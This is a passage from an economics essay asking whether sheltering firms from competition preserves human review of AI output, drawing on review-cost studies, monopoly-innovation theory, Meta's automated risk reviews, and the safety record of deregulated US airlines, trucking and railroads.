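They also assume that the smaller firms produce as much as the larger ones, but Kim and Koning did not measure output. A high valuation reflects investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Buteau, in *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, notes that the Y Combinator startups chose their own AI labels, perhaps for marketing reasons, and that the workforce records date from January 2025. AI agents have improved greatly since then. The findings are also correlations and compare startups with other startups,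 not with dominant firms.

The study suggests that the savings come from building AI into the product, which predicted a workforce smaller by about 10 workers. For example, Gamma, an AI presentation company, serves millions of users with roughly 30 employees because customers make their own slides with its software instead of sending requests to designers. AI-native firms' job advertisements were also 2.6 times as likely to name tools such as coding assistants, but mentioning those tools didn't predict a smaller workforce. A dominant firm that only gives its existing staff AI tools may therefore not catch up.

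But a dominant firm could learn to reorganise around AI. In a field experiment with 515 startups, *Mapping AI into Production* found that firms shown how others had reorganised around AI discovered 44% more uses for it. An entrant's cost advantage may therefore include savings that a dominant firm can copy while keeping its human checkers. Only the savings from having no checkers force the dominant firm to choose between cutting its costs and keeping human oversight.

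Headcount doesn't show whether a firm has cut human oversight. An AI-native firm may have fewer workers because it needs fewer salespeople or junior staff, while its experienced engineers still watch the system closely. Its customers may also do some of the checking, as when a Gamma user corrects a slide before presenting it. A firm can also lose oversight while keeping the same number of reviewers. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes experts so overloaded with AI output that they burn out and leave. Their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust the AI more and approve its work quickly.

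### The cost of checking

Measurements of review time come closer to the part of the cost advantage that matters here. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, experienced professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves, at a cost of $361. Reviewing an AI model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. (The review figure comes from the time experts spent grading the work for the study, so ordinary review may take more or less time.)

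OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a draft for less than $1, 474 times cheaper than the professional, but graders preferred its work to the professional's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one draft and redoes the task whenever the draft isn't good enough, the average cost is about $306. If the expert instead requests new drafts until one is good enough, the cost is about $221. Reviewed AI work is therefore only 1.18 to 1.63 times cheaper than unaided work.

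Much of that cost was for redoing poor drafts, which newer models should reduce, but the cost of review remains even if every draft is perfect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review takes 27% of the time an expert would need to do the task, so having people review every GPT-5 draft can't be more than about 3.6 times faster than unaided work. A perfect draft would cost about $87 with review and less than $1 without it.

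That looks like a drastic cost reduction by any standard, but a firm has other expenses, such as sales, insurance and office space. If review costs r per task and everything else costs o, then with constant elasticity the saving from dropping review is drastic when

r ≥ o/(e − 1)

With r at $86 and an elasticity of 2, skipping review is drastic only if the firm's other costs are $86 a task or less. At an elasticity of 4, that limit rises to about $258. A consultancy whose main expense is people reading documents could easily be in this range. The lender described earlier is much less exposed, because its net disadvantage was $40 on a cost of $240, which would be drastic only at an elasticity of 6 or more.

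Other evidence on checking is rougher. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a survey by Foxit, which sells document software. Executives estimated that AI saved them 4.6 hours a week and that they spent about 4.3 hours checking its output. If they are right, skipping the checks would free about 11% of a 40-hour week. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a Google figure for software: authors spend about 60 minutes getting each change through review, not counting the reviewer's time.

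As AI gets cheaper, review will probably become a larger share of the cost of overseen work, as Catalini and colleagues' argument implies. Whether this makes displacement more likely depends on demand. Suppose checking costs $10 a report and all other costs fall from $50 to $10 for both firms. If demand has a constant elasticity of 2, dropping the checkers becomes a drastic cost advantage, because it now halves the entrant's cost instead of cutting it by a sixth. With the straight-line demand used earlier, the dominant firm becomes safer. The saving an entrant needs to displace it rises from $40 to $80 a report, and in the Cournot model the dominant firm's profit when both firms compete rises from $100 to $544. At such low prices, customers already buy most of the reports they want, so a further price cut brings in little new business.

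Errors reduce the cost advantage of skipping review. In Lijo's model, when a draft contains an error, a person looking for it takes 5 minutes on average to find it and another 10 to fix it. An error that gets through causes 600 minutes of work later. Review therefore saves time on average whenever the chance that a draft contains an error is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If a firm's AI makes errors more often than this, skipping review raises the firm's costs, provided that the firm has to deal with the errors itself.

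Showing that a model is accurate enough is also expensive. Lijo calculates that a firm would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. An entrant that skips these audits has a lower entry cost than one that does them.

Whether a firm gains from checking depends heavily on how much of the damage from errors it bears. If it bears only a tenth, it loses 60 minutes per error instead of 600, and checking is worthwhile for the firm only when more than 10% of drafts contain an error. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the firm would save money by dropping its checkers, even though the total damage from errors would far exceed the cost of checking.

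## When would a dominant firm with no rivals drop oversight anyway?

If the law keeps every competitor out of the market for AI-drafted reports, the dominant firm can keep its checkers for as long as it likes. But its owners would still be richer without the checkers, and the amount they would gain grows as AI gets cheaper.

### The replacement effect

As before, each report costs the firm $60, including the checking, and it sells 20 a day at $80 for a daily profit of $400. If it dismisses its checkers and its cost falls to $50, its best price is $75. It then sells 25 reports and earns $625, a gain of $225 a day. In general, saving s dollars a report raises the monopolist's daily profit by

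20s + s²/4

The first term is what the firm saves on the 20 reports it already sells. The second is the extra profit from cutting the price and selling more.

Arrow compared a monopolist's gain with the gain to a firm in a competitive industry, where no firm has a monopoly profit to begin with. Suppose many firms produce reports for $60 each, and competition holds the price at $60. Then one firm alone gets the cheaper method, which lowers its cost to $50 per report. It charges just under $60, sells about 40 reports a day, and earns about $400 a day.

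| Unit cost without oversight | Monopolist's daily gain | Daily gain of a firm that earned nothing before | Monopolist's gain as a share of the other firm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $225 | $400 | 56% |
| $40 | $500 | $800 | 63% |
| $20 | $1,200 | $1,600 | 75% |

At a cost of $20, both firms end up earning $1,600. But the monopolist was already earning $400, so a quarter of its new profit only replaces the old, which economists call the replacement effect. Arrow showed that the gap between the two firms' gains can't exceed the old monopoly profit, $400 here. As both gains grow, the monopolist's rises from 56% of the competitive firm's to 75%. A sheltered firm has less reason to drop oversight than a competitive firm, but the difference matters less as AI's cost advantage grows.

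Arrow was asking how much a firm would pay for an invention. A firm that already uses AI may have to pay almost nothing to stop checking the AI's output. If so, even a monopolist's smaller gain is enough reason to stop.

The effect also requires customers to buy more when the price falls, as Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008) point out in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*. If customers needed exactly 20 reports a day, saving $10 per report would be worth $200 a day to whichever firm supplied them, with or without market power. Shelter from competition would then not reduce the motive for cutting oversight. Services that people can't do without are probably close to this case.

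### What has to outweigh the gain

With no rivals, a firm keeps oversight only if

accident losses + legal penalties + owners' preference ≥ gain from dropping oversight

Accident losses here are the extra losses the firm itself would bear without oversight, and penalties are those it expects to pay. The owners' preference is the profit they are willing to give up to keep people in charge. If accident losses and penalties are both zero, the owners must give up the whole gain from dropping oversight in order to keep it.

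Suppose that dropping the checkers would cost the firm an average of $100 a day in accidents and $80 a day in fines.

| Unit cost without oversight | Daily gain | Preference needed | Share of the profit available without checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $225 | $45 | 7% |
| $40 | $500 | $320 | 36% |
| $20 | $1,200 | $1,020 | 64% |

Some owners would probably give up 7% of their possible profit to keep people in charge. A founder who controls the company might even give up 64%, but a pension fund that holds the shares to pay for its members' retirement probably wouldn't.

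Accident losses may also rise with sales. If accidents instead cost the firm $5 per report sold, the owners would still have to give up about $926 a day in the last case.

Shelter does at least let owners act on such a preference, but how long oversight then lasts depends on who they are.

### The cost of changing over

Arrow's comparison assumes that a firm can adopt a new method without trouble. Holmes and colleagues collect cases in which output initially fell. When Japanese steelmakers switched to a new type of furnace in the 1950s and 1960s, their productivity dropped by about 14% and took three years to approach its old level. General Motors installed robots in the 1980s that smashed cars and sprayed paint everywhere, and many of its factories ran far below capacity for months.

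A monopolist loses more from such disruption because it earns more on each sale. If our monopolist had to stop selling for 30 days, it would lose $12,000. A competitive firm that sold the same 20 reports a day at a margin of $1 would lose only $600.

This may explain why some sheltered firms keep old working practices. For nearly a century, American and Canadian mines were the only suppliers of iron ore to steel plants in the Midwest. When they faced serious competition in the early 1980s, they changed their union work rules, and productivity then surged. Holmes and colleagues argue that the mines could have changed the rules earlier, but would have risked a long strike, which would have cost them more while ore prices were high. They accept that the mines may also have come to expect a shorter strike, or none.

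Still, the protection weakens as the cost advantage grows. Our monopolist would recover its $12,000 in 54 days if its cost fell to $50, and in 10 days if it fell to $20.

Dropping review may not cause much disruption either. A steelmaker needs new furnaces to change its process, but a firm whose AI already drafts its reports only has to stop holding them for approval, and it can start with the least risky ones. I expect disruption to be a weaker protection for people who check the work than for people who do it.

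A cautious monopolist might still hesitate to drop oversight, because a mistake can be hard to reverse. United Airlines' automated baggage system at Denver airport mangled and misplaced luggage, yet the airline used a reduced version of it for a decade before returning to manual handling. A firm that dismisses its experienced checkers may struggle to replace them.

### Adopting before a newcomer does

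A dominant firm's incentives change if someone else could use the cheaper method. Clement's *Competition Monopoly* recounts a 1982 argument by the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery that a monopolist often has the stronger incentive to adopt a technology first, because it has a monopoly to lose.

Suppose one firm can buy exclusive rights to an AI system that produces reports for $50 each without checkers. If a newcomer buys the rights and the two firms compete as in the Cournot model, the newcomer earns $400 a day and the dominant firm's profit falls to $100. If the dominant firm buys them, it earns $625. The dominant firm will therefore pay up to $525 a day for the rights, the difference between $625 and $100, and outbid the newcomer, which will pay at most $400. Without the threat of entry, the dominant firm would gain only $225 a day by dropping oversight.

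If the system cut the cost to $20, the reduction would be drastic and both firms would value the rights at $1,600.

Other economists showed that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that the result assumes nobody can resell a patent. If firms can, a newcomer that is better at developing the technology wins the patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that the argument comes from a model with no randomness, in which even a tiny lead lets the monopolist shut out its rival.

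Changeover disruption can also reverse the result. In Holmes and colleagues' model, which gives less weight to later periods, when the dominant firm has only a small advantage over its rivals, a rival gets the technology if the disruption lasts more than twice as long as the period of lower costs that follows. That is a very long disruption, but they add that a shorter one can be enough if customers who leave during the changeover never return.

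Dropping oversight can keep a newcomer out, even though a firm can't patent the decision to stop checking. Suppose entering the market costs the equivalent of $300 a day, and the newcomer's reports cost $50 each. Before covering that entry cost, the newcomer would earn $400 a day against a dominant firm that kept its checkers, but only $278 against one that had dismissed them and cut its own cost to $50 a report. So it enters only if the dominant firm keeps its checkers.

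So a firm that fears entry may have more reason to drop oversight than one that faces no threat of entry. In this example, blocking entry removes more than half of the motive, but the original $225 remains.

Gilbert and Newbery also recognised that a monopolist might buy a technology and never use it. Owners who valued oversight at more than $225 a day could buy the exclusive system and leave it unused. They would keep their checkers and their $400 profit, but they would have to outbid the newcomer.

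### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a well-documented example of a rich company replacing human reviewers. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Reviewers used these assessments to judge whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content.

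Under the old system, a product team couldn't release an update until human assessors approved it. Under the new one, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, for instance when the risks are new or the team asks for it.

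Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. A former executive expected more harm to people outside the company, which a firm has the least reason to consider.

Meta answered that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it audits those decisions, and that it still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta neither confirmed nor denied these details when Burleigh (2025) asked about them for Fortune, in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*. Meta also said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating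 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec*.

Job cuts followed in October 2025. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* describes a memo in which Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance, told staff that automation meant the company needed fewer roles. Protti (2026) later gave Meta's fullest defence in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. The company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. He wrote that AI catches problems while engineers are still writing the code, and that in most cases it makes a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest questions. He described manual processes as "the fallback — not the default".

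If Protti is right about quality, the automated reviews may reduce Meta's accident losses as well as its costs. Meta makes a similar argument about content moderation. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the company said its language models made 13% fewer errors than human moderators and caught 10% more violations of its rules. Meta produced those figures itself, and they don't cover risk reviews.

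The case shows that a company can cut human review it could easily afford, since investors valued Meta at $1.46 trillion at the time. It can't show that market power caused the decision, or how often other rich companies do the same. Meta also had rivals, and Allyn and Bond name growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one reason Meta wanted to move faster. Someone who favors shielding firms from competition could therefore argue that Meta had too little protection.

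An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has required Meta to conduct privacy reviews since 2012, but the company still automated most of its reviews. For products and user data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms, the documents left decisions and oversight with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. Allyn and Bond suggest that this could partly protect European users from the change.

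Penalties can be very large, but they are hard to predict. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and harmful content. The case concerned earlier conduct, not the automated reviews. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the law allowed nearly $219.5 billion, while Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion. Another 46 states and two territories had settled their cases for $459 million in total. The judge cited deceptive statements spanning more than 11 years, and the state's attorney general said an appeal could take three or four more years.

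A penalty that may arrive so late deters a firm much less. If managers see a one-in-five chance of paying $25 billion in ten years, the expected penalty is worth about $1.9 billion today at an interest rate of 10%. A permanent saving of $193 million a year would offset it. By comparison, the Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder, reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year from automating content moderation.

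## Did competition make airlines, trucking and railroads less safe?

Meta is a single company, and nobody can observe what it would have done with fewer rivals. Older industries offer broader evidence. The United States loosened its economic controls on airlines, trucking and railroads between 1978 and 1980. All three had already been reporting their accidents for years, so their records show what happened to safeguards when the rules of competition changed.

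### What deregulation changed

For decades, federal agencies had controlled which firms could enter these industries and what they charged. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed those controls in stages, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 did much the same for interstate trucking, exposing existing firms in both industries to more competition.

Since 1887, federal law had required railroads to publish standard prices and carry goods for anyone who paid them. Railroads couldn't offer a customer a private discount, and they needed permission to close a line that lost money, so they could do little when trucks, pipelines and barges began taking their traffic. The Staggers Act of 1980 let them set most of their own rates, sign private contracts and drop unprofitable lines. As the Cato Institute points out, the act also made a financially stable industry an explicit goal, and some customers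 kept the right to appeal against high rates.

Deregulation exposed airlines and trucking firms to new competitors, but it mainly gave railroads a chance to make money. Airlines and trucking should therefore have become less safe if shelter from competition protects safety, and railroads should have become safer if profit does.

### Why economists expected more accidents

Theory suggested that competition would reduce safety, especially in airlines and trucking. In *Deregulation and Safety*, Savage (2003) explains that a new firm pays for training and equipment immediately, while the crashes they prevent are rare and spread over many years. An inexperienced owner may also honestly underestimate what a crash would cost.

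Other newcomers might charge the price of a careful firm, skimp on safety and leave before customers noticed. Regulation had discouraged this by keeping the same firms in business for decades, which gave them a reputation to lose, as in Klein and Leffler's bond argument. Many trucking workers belonged to unions, which tend to make workplaces safer because they represent older and more cautious workers, but new firms were less likely to have unions.

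The last worry was about firms close to bankruptcy. Like the shareholders of a bank with little capital, their owners have little left to lose from a gamble. They can save money on maintenance and training, and if a major crash follows, bankruptcy protects them from most of the claims.

Insurance could correct this if insurers charged each airline according to its own record. But Moses and Savage (1990) observe in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that insurers usually based premiums on the whole industry's record.

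### Do poorer airlines have more accidents?

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) is the most careful early test of whether profitability affects safety. Rose compared the accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines in each year from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin the year before. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and taxes. Using the previous year's margin helps separate cause from effect, because an accident also reduces profits in the year it happens.

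The average airline in the sample had about 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years. Rose therefore used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events. In simplified form:

expected accidents = flights × exp(b × margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights and whether it flew in Alaska. The model also controls for the year, because flying became much safer for everyone over the three decades.

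Rose estimated b at about −0.97. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate of b is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

As with Keeley's banks, good managers might produce both profits and safety. Rose checked this by comparing each airline with itself over time. In that comparison, the link between profit and safety was stronger and more precisely estimated, which is hard to explain by differences in management between airlines.

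The effect seems to depend on an airline's size. For the 15 smallest airlines, b was between about −2.0 and −2.8, while for the six largest, Rose found no clear effect. Based on the accident data alone, this difference could be due to chance. Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, and the differences between airline sizes in the incident data were too large to attribute to chance.

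At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so this could mean more danger or more honest reporting. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, and that regulators may watch them more closely.

Rose warns against using these findings to argue for or against deregulation. To judge it, one would also need to know how much it changed airlines' profits, and whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety before. They could have been spending too much, because regulated airlines couldn't compete on price and competed on quality instead, when some passengers might have preferred a cheaper ticket.

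*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) adds that about three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. Richer airlines may have been quicker to buy the safer jets of the 1960s and 1970s. If so, their money still made them safer, but through new equipment rather than more careful daily work.

### Air safety after 1978

Flying didn't become more dangerous after deregulation. Moses and Savage calculate that large airlines had 36% fewer accidents per flight in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Rose (1991) reports in *Fear of Flying?*, a survey of the research, that accidents starting with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54% for accidents of all kinds. If airlines had been cutting maintenance dangerously, we would expect equipment-failure accidents to have fallen by less than accidents overall. A study of 42 jet engines,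 also covered in the survey, found that airlines left more time between workshop visits after deregulation, but engines were no more likely to shut down.

Savage, using data up to 1996, finds a more mixed record. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling in line with their earlier trend until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s, but accidents per flight stopped falling around 1980 and ended up well above where the trend of the 1960s and 1970s would have put them. The two measures can diverge because flights got longer and most of the danger is in taking off and landing. Savage attributes the lack of progress in accidents per flight to a lack of new technology comparable to the jets and air traffic control of earlier decades, and doubts that deregulation held technology back.

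Airlines showed signs of strain that didn't appear in accident rates. Moses and Savage describe airlines hiring less experienced pilots as demand for flights grew. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, 10% of pilots said their airline frequently pressed them to break the rules by flying with equipment out of order, and another 40% said it sometimes did. The union wasn't a neutral source, but pilots whose airlines were losing money were more likely to believe that deregulation had harmed safety. A pilot can refuse to fly an unsafe plane, much as a reviewer can block an AI system's decision, but an airline under financial pressure can discourage pilots from using that authority without taking it away.

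Savage suggests that accidents may not increase until some time after such cuts, because a struggling airline can rely for a while on the staff it trained and the aircraft it bought in better years. Similarly, a firm that stopped training people to review AI could keep catching most errors until its experienced reviewers left.

The record of new airlines is mixed. Most studies of the early entrants found that they had no more accidents per flight than established airlines. But passengers on 19 new jet airlines faced a risk of death of about 1 in 870,000 per flight between 1979 and 1986, compared with 1 in 7.4 million on American domestic jets as a whole. The figure for new airlines rests on only three fatal crashes, each at a different airline. In the early 1990s, Savage found about 50% more accidents and incidents per flight at new jet airlines than at established ones. One of the new airlines,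 ValuJet, stopped flying in 1996 after a crash near Miami exposed serious maintenance problems.

Airlines lost few passengers after fatal crashes. According to Rose's survey, these crashes had virtually no effect on demand for an airline's flights before deregulation. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal crash lost perhaps 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though this estimate comes from only 13 accidents. If the change is real, competition increased the loss by giving passengers other airlines to choose from, so an airline sheltered from competition had more profit to lose but less reason to fear that a crash would reduce it.

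### Extra deaths in the air, fewer on the road

Savage made a rough estimate of how many deaths deregulation caused and prevented each year.

| Effect of airline deregulation | Change in deaths per year |
|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 |
| Jet airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 |
| Small commuter aircraft replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 |
| Travellers flying instead of driving | −205 to −307 |

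Savage estimated how many deaths result from airlines' financial trouble. Airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy protection operated 960,000 flights a year. At the average rate of 17.7 deaths per million flights, those flights would have about 17 deaths a year. Rose's results imply that an airline with a very low profit margin has 14.8% more accidents, which would add 2.5 deaths a year.

Savage attributes a total of 9 to 12 extra air travel deaths a year to deregulation. Fewer than four result from weak new airlines and financial trouble, the effects closest to a firm cutting its safeguards. The rest result from airlines using smaller aircraft on some routes.

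The number of lives saved on the roads is much larger. Savage and a co-author estimated that deregulation lowered fares by 8.6% and increased the number of flights by 6.7%, and that people drove about 2.2% less as a result. Even a small shift from driving to flying saves many lives, because driving was nearly 50 times as deadly per mile. The number saved depends on how many people would otherwise have driven, which is hard to establish. Rose thinks another study's figure of 1,700 lives a year is implausibly high, but calculates that even a fifth of that effect would save more than 300 a year.

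Airlines did not save these lives by taking more care. Even so, this shows how sheltering a firm from competition can make people less safe, since the firm can charge more and its customers may turn to something more dangerous. If shelter made AI with human oversight expensive, for instance, some people might use a cheaper system that nobody checks.

### Cost pressure in later decades

A more recent paper, *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022), examines financial pressure directly, using monthly counts of accidents and serious incidents at American airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by an 8% to 9% rise in accidents and serious incidents, or about one extra every two months. Accidents also rose with interest rates and stock market volatility. The fuel result is less secure than the others because it appears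 only with a three-month delay.

Stamolampros then asked whether managers were cutting back or whether hard times were making employees stressed and careless. Inspectors found more violations of workplace safety rules after fuel prices and interest rates rose. Those violations helped to predict accidents, but employees' ratings of their airlines didn't. This suggests that managers' decisions were responsible, although workplace violations are only a rough measure of how well an airline maintains its planes.

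The study also comes close to testing whether shelter from competition makes airlines safer. Accidents tended to be fewer when a small number of airlines held more of the market, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, and it was not significant in the models that controlled for violations or employees' ratings. The evidence that cost pressure does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that concentration prevents it.

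More profit may not always mean more safety, either. *Flying safe*, by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, describes a 2013 study in which Madsen argued that airlines take the most risk when they are close to their profit target. An airline far above its target doesn't need to cut safety spending, and an airline far below its target gains little from cutting it. If that's right, a very profitable company could still cut safety spending whenever its investors expected slightly more profit than it was about to earn.

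Khadivar and colleagues studied airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. After allowing for financial health, they found more accidents at airlines whose directors were less qualified, sat on too many other boards or changed often. Airlines whose chief executives had served longer had fewer accidents, as did airlines in countries with stronger law enforcement. These are correlations, but they suggest that two equally profitable firms can differ a good deal in safety, depending on who runs them and how strongly their countries enforce the law.

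### Trucking

As predicted, many small trucking firms with worse-than-average safety records entered the industry after 1980, and fierce price competition drove out many middle-sized ones. But Savage finds that the number of fatal crashes involving large trucks stayed fairly constant over the next two decades while the distance trucks travelled doubled, so the rate per mile roughly halved.

All roads became safer in this period because of seat belts, better vehicles, better emergency care and less drunk driving. But the rate for trucks seems to have fallen faster than the rate for vehicles in general.

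Congress passed new safety laws in 1982, 1984 and 1986, so it would be a mistake to credit competition for trucking's safety record after 1980. The laws tightened vehicle standards and paid for more safety audits and roadside inspections. They also created a national commercial driver's licence with uniform tests, so that a driver banned in one state could no longer keep driving on a licence from another. Before 1980, limits on entry had provided some protection by keeping new operators out. Afterwards, the government had to check firms and drivers directly. We can't tell how many crashes there would have been if Congress had opened the industry to competition without passing the safety laws.

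Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, used government surveys from 1973 to 2001 and found that worker injury rates in trucking hardly changed. But the surveys omit many self-employed drivers, who may be under the most pressure to work when tired or to delay repairs.

Cheaper trucking also reduced safety indirectly, because some freight moved from railroads to trucks, which are more dangerous. Savage cites one estimate that this caused between 30 and 230 extra deaths a year. The effect on freight seems to have been the opposite of the effect on passengers, whom deregulation moved to the safer form of transport.

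### Railroads

Railroad safety got worse before deregulation and better after it. The industry had been getting safer for decades until the 1960s. Then its finances collapsed. The Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry, went bankrupt, and other railroads put off track repairs while running heavier freight cars. Rails broke and trains derailed. In a series of accidents in 1969, tank cars burst, with disastrous results for people living beside the tracks.

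The rate of accidents caused by bad track rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978. In 1973, railroad workers had a lower injury rate than workers in trucking, aviation or manufacturing, but their rate climbed quickly through the rest of the decade. It began to fall in 1980, and by the mid-1990s it was again the lowest of the four. The rate of collisions and derailments fell by 75% between 1978 and the mid-1990s.

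Ellig and McLaughlin, in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, tried to separate the effects of economic deregulation and safety rules on railroad accidents. Accidents at the major freight railroads fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, although trains were covering twice the distance. They measured regulation by using software to count words such as "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rules that applied to railroads. The number of safety restrictions quadrupled after 1975, but Ellig and McLaughlin attribute about 89% of the fall in the accident rate to economic deregulation under the Staggers Act. They think safety rules helped mostly before 1980, when railroads lacked the money and the incentive to maintain their track.

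The 89% figure is less certain than it looks. Every major railroad was deregulated in the same year, so no similar group remained under the old rules for comparison. In addition, word counts measure how many rules exist, not how well anyone enforces them, and the main dispute is about enforcement.

Railroads said they spent more on track because deregulation had made them profitable. Safety regulators told Congress in 1995 that the railroads "simply had the money" to do what inspectors had been asking for. Savage's figures partly support both accounts. Inspections rose sharply after 1978, the same year that accidents began to fall, while spending on track began rising sharply only in 1982. From then until the mid-1990s, inspections and spending rose together, so statistics can't separate their effects.

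Railroads also moved more freight in trains that went straight from one place to another, which meant less sorting of cars in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen. Sorting fell from 30% of the distance trains covered in the mid-1970s to about 11% a generation later. That would have prevented many accidents even if nobody had taken more care.

Still, both sides accept that railroads needed money to become safer. They disagree about whether railroads would have spent it on track without pressure from inspectors.

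### Railroads with fewer rivals

Railroads also merged. North America had more than 40 major railroads in 1980 and only seven by 2003, and accidents continued to fall. Stout (2026), in *How the Railway Safety Act Risks Derailing Innovation*, reports that the train accident rate dropped by more than 38% over the past two decades, and by at least 61% for trains carrying hazardous materials. (Stout's institute receives money from companies, including some with an interest in its work.)

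This shows that a concentrated industry can keep getting safer, but not that concentration was the reason. Freight prices fell after 1980, and trucks still competed for much of the traffic, so mergers didn't simply turn railroads into monopolies. An industry-wide accident rate also can't show how much safer railroads would have been if they had cut fewer costs, because better equipment could have lowered the rate by more than staff cuts raised it.

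The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* examined American airlines and railroads and the British nuclear industry in 2001, to learn what might happen when electricity companies faced competition. It concluded that deregulation could be compatible with a reasonable safety record, but found some harm in all three industries. The main causes included financial pressure, mergers of companies with different attitudes to safety, greater use of contractors and job cuts. Large and rapid changes were especially hard to manage. Several of these problems can also occur at a rich company with few rivals.

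*The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin* opposes the bill, arguing that higher costs would shrink the railroads and leave them less to invest. It argues that many such investments reduce both costs and accidents. Trains can run faster on new track, for example, and they derail less often. The argument is much weaker for a safeguard that mainly adds to costs, such as paying a person to watch a machine that rarely fails.

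### Profit, shelter and safety rules

Before 1980, regulation kept out new railroads, but this protection didn't make the existing ones profitable, because trucks and barges could carry much of the same freight and price controls stopped railroads from responding. Similarly, an exclusive licence to offer AI with human reviewers would be worth little if customers could buy something similar from a company that didn't need the licence.

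Even where shelter from competition raises profits, the gain in safety may be modest. Rose estimates that a profit margin 10 percentage points higher would mean about 9% fewer accidents for airlines overall and roughly 18% to 24% fewer for the smallest. Rose found no clear effect for the largest airlines, the group a dominant firm would belong to. Large airlines may already have been spending as much on safety as regulators could make them spend.

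Safety rules appear to have had larger effects in some cases. In 1978, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposed much stricter rules on commuter airlines, covering pilots' qualifications, crew training and maintenance. The death rate per passenger on these airlines was less than half as high in 1979–85 as in 1970–78. A switch to larger, safer aircraft explains part of the fall, but the fall was greatest in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules addressed.

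Congress removed controls on prices and entry in all three industries but kept their safety rules. The record therefore can't show how competition would affect a safeguard that no law requires. It supports the narrower claim that firms facing more competition can remain safe while a public body sets minimum standards and checks that firms meet them.

Competition makes that checking harder. Between 1978 and 1985, the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 to 148 while the FAA lost staff, and the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. The FAA admitted that it had left most routine inspections undone while it certified new airlines. It began to catch up in 1984 with major audits and large fines. Accidents didn't rise, but Savage doubts that anyone can know how close they came to rising. A regulator of AI companies would face the same problem if many small firms entered at once,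 so one advantage of having only a few firms is that they would be easier to inspect.

Transport also differs from AI oversight in who suffers when a safeguard fails. A derailment wrecks the railroad's own train and track, and a plane crash kills the airline's customers in public view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study found that safety held up best where it also made firms more productive. The lender's reviewers don't make it more productive by protecting wrongly refused applicants, and if the lender dismisses them, the resulting harm leaves no physical evidence for an inspector to find.

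## What kept people in jobs that machines could do on trains and aircraft?

American railroads had far fewer accidents in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and far fewer people on each train, so we can't infer from accident rates whether firms kept the people who watch the machines. The history of particular jobs is more useful. Firemen, flight engineers and second pilots all kept their jobs after manufacturers built equipment that could do at least part of their work, and the records show who wanted to keep them and why.

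### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to feed its boiler. A diesel has no boiler to feed, but in 1937 American railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesels. The union argued that the fireman was a second lookout who could stop the train if the engineer (the driver) collapsed.

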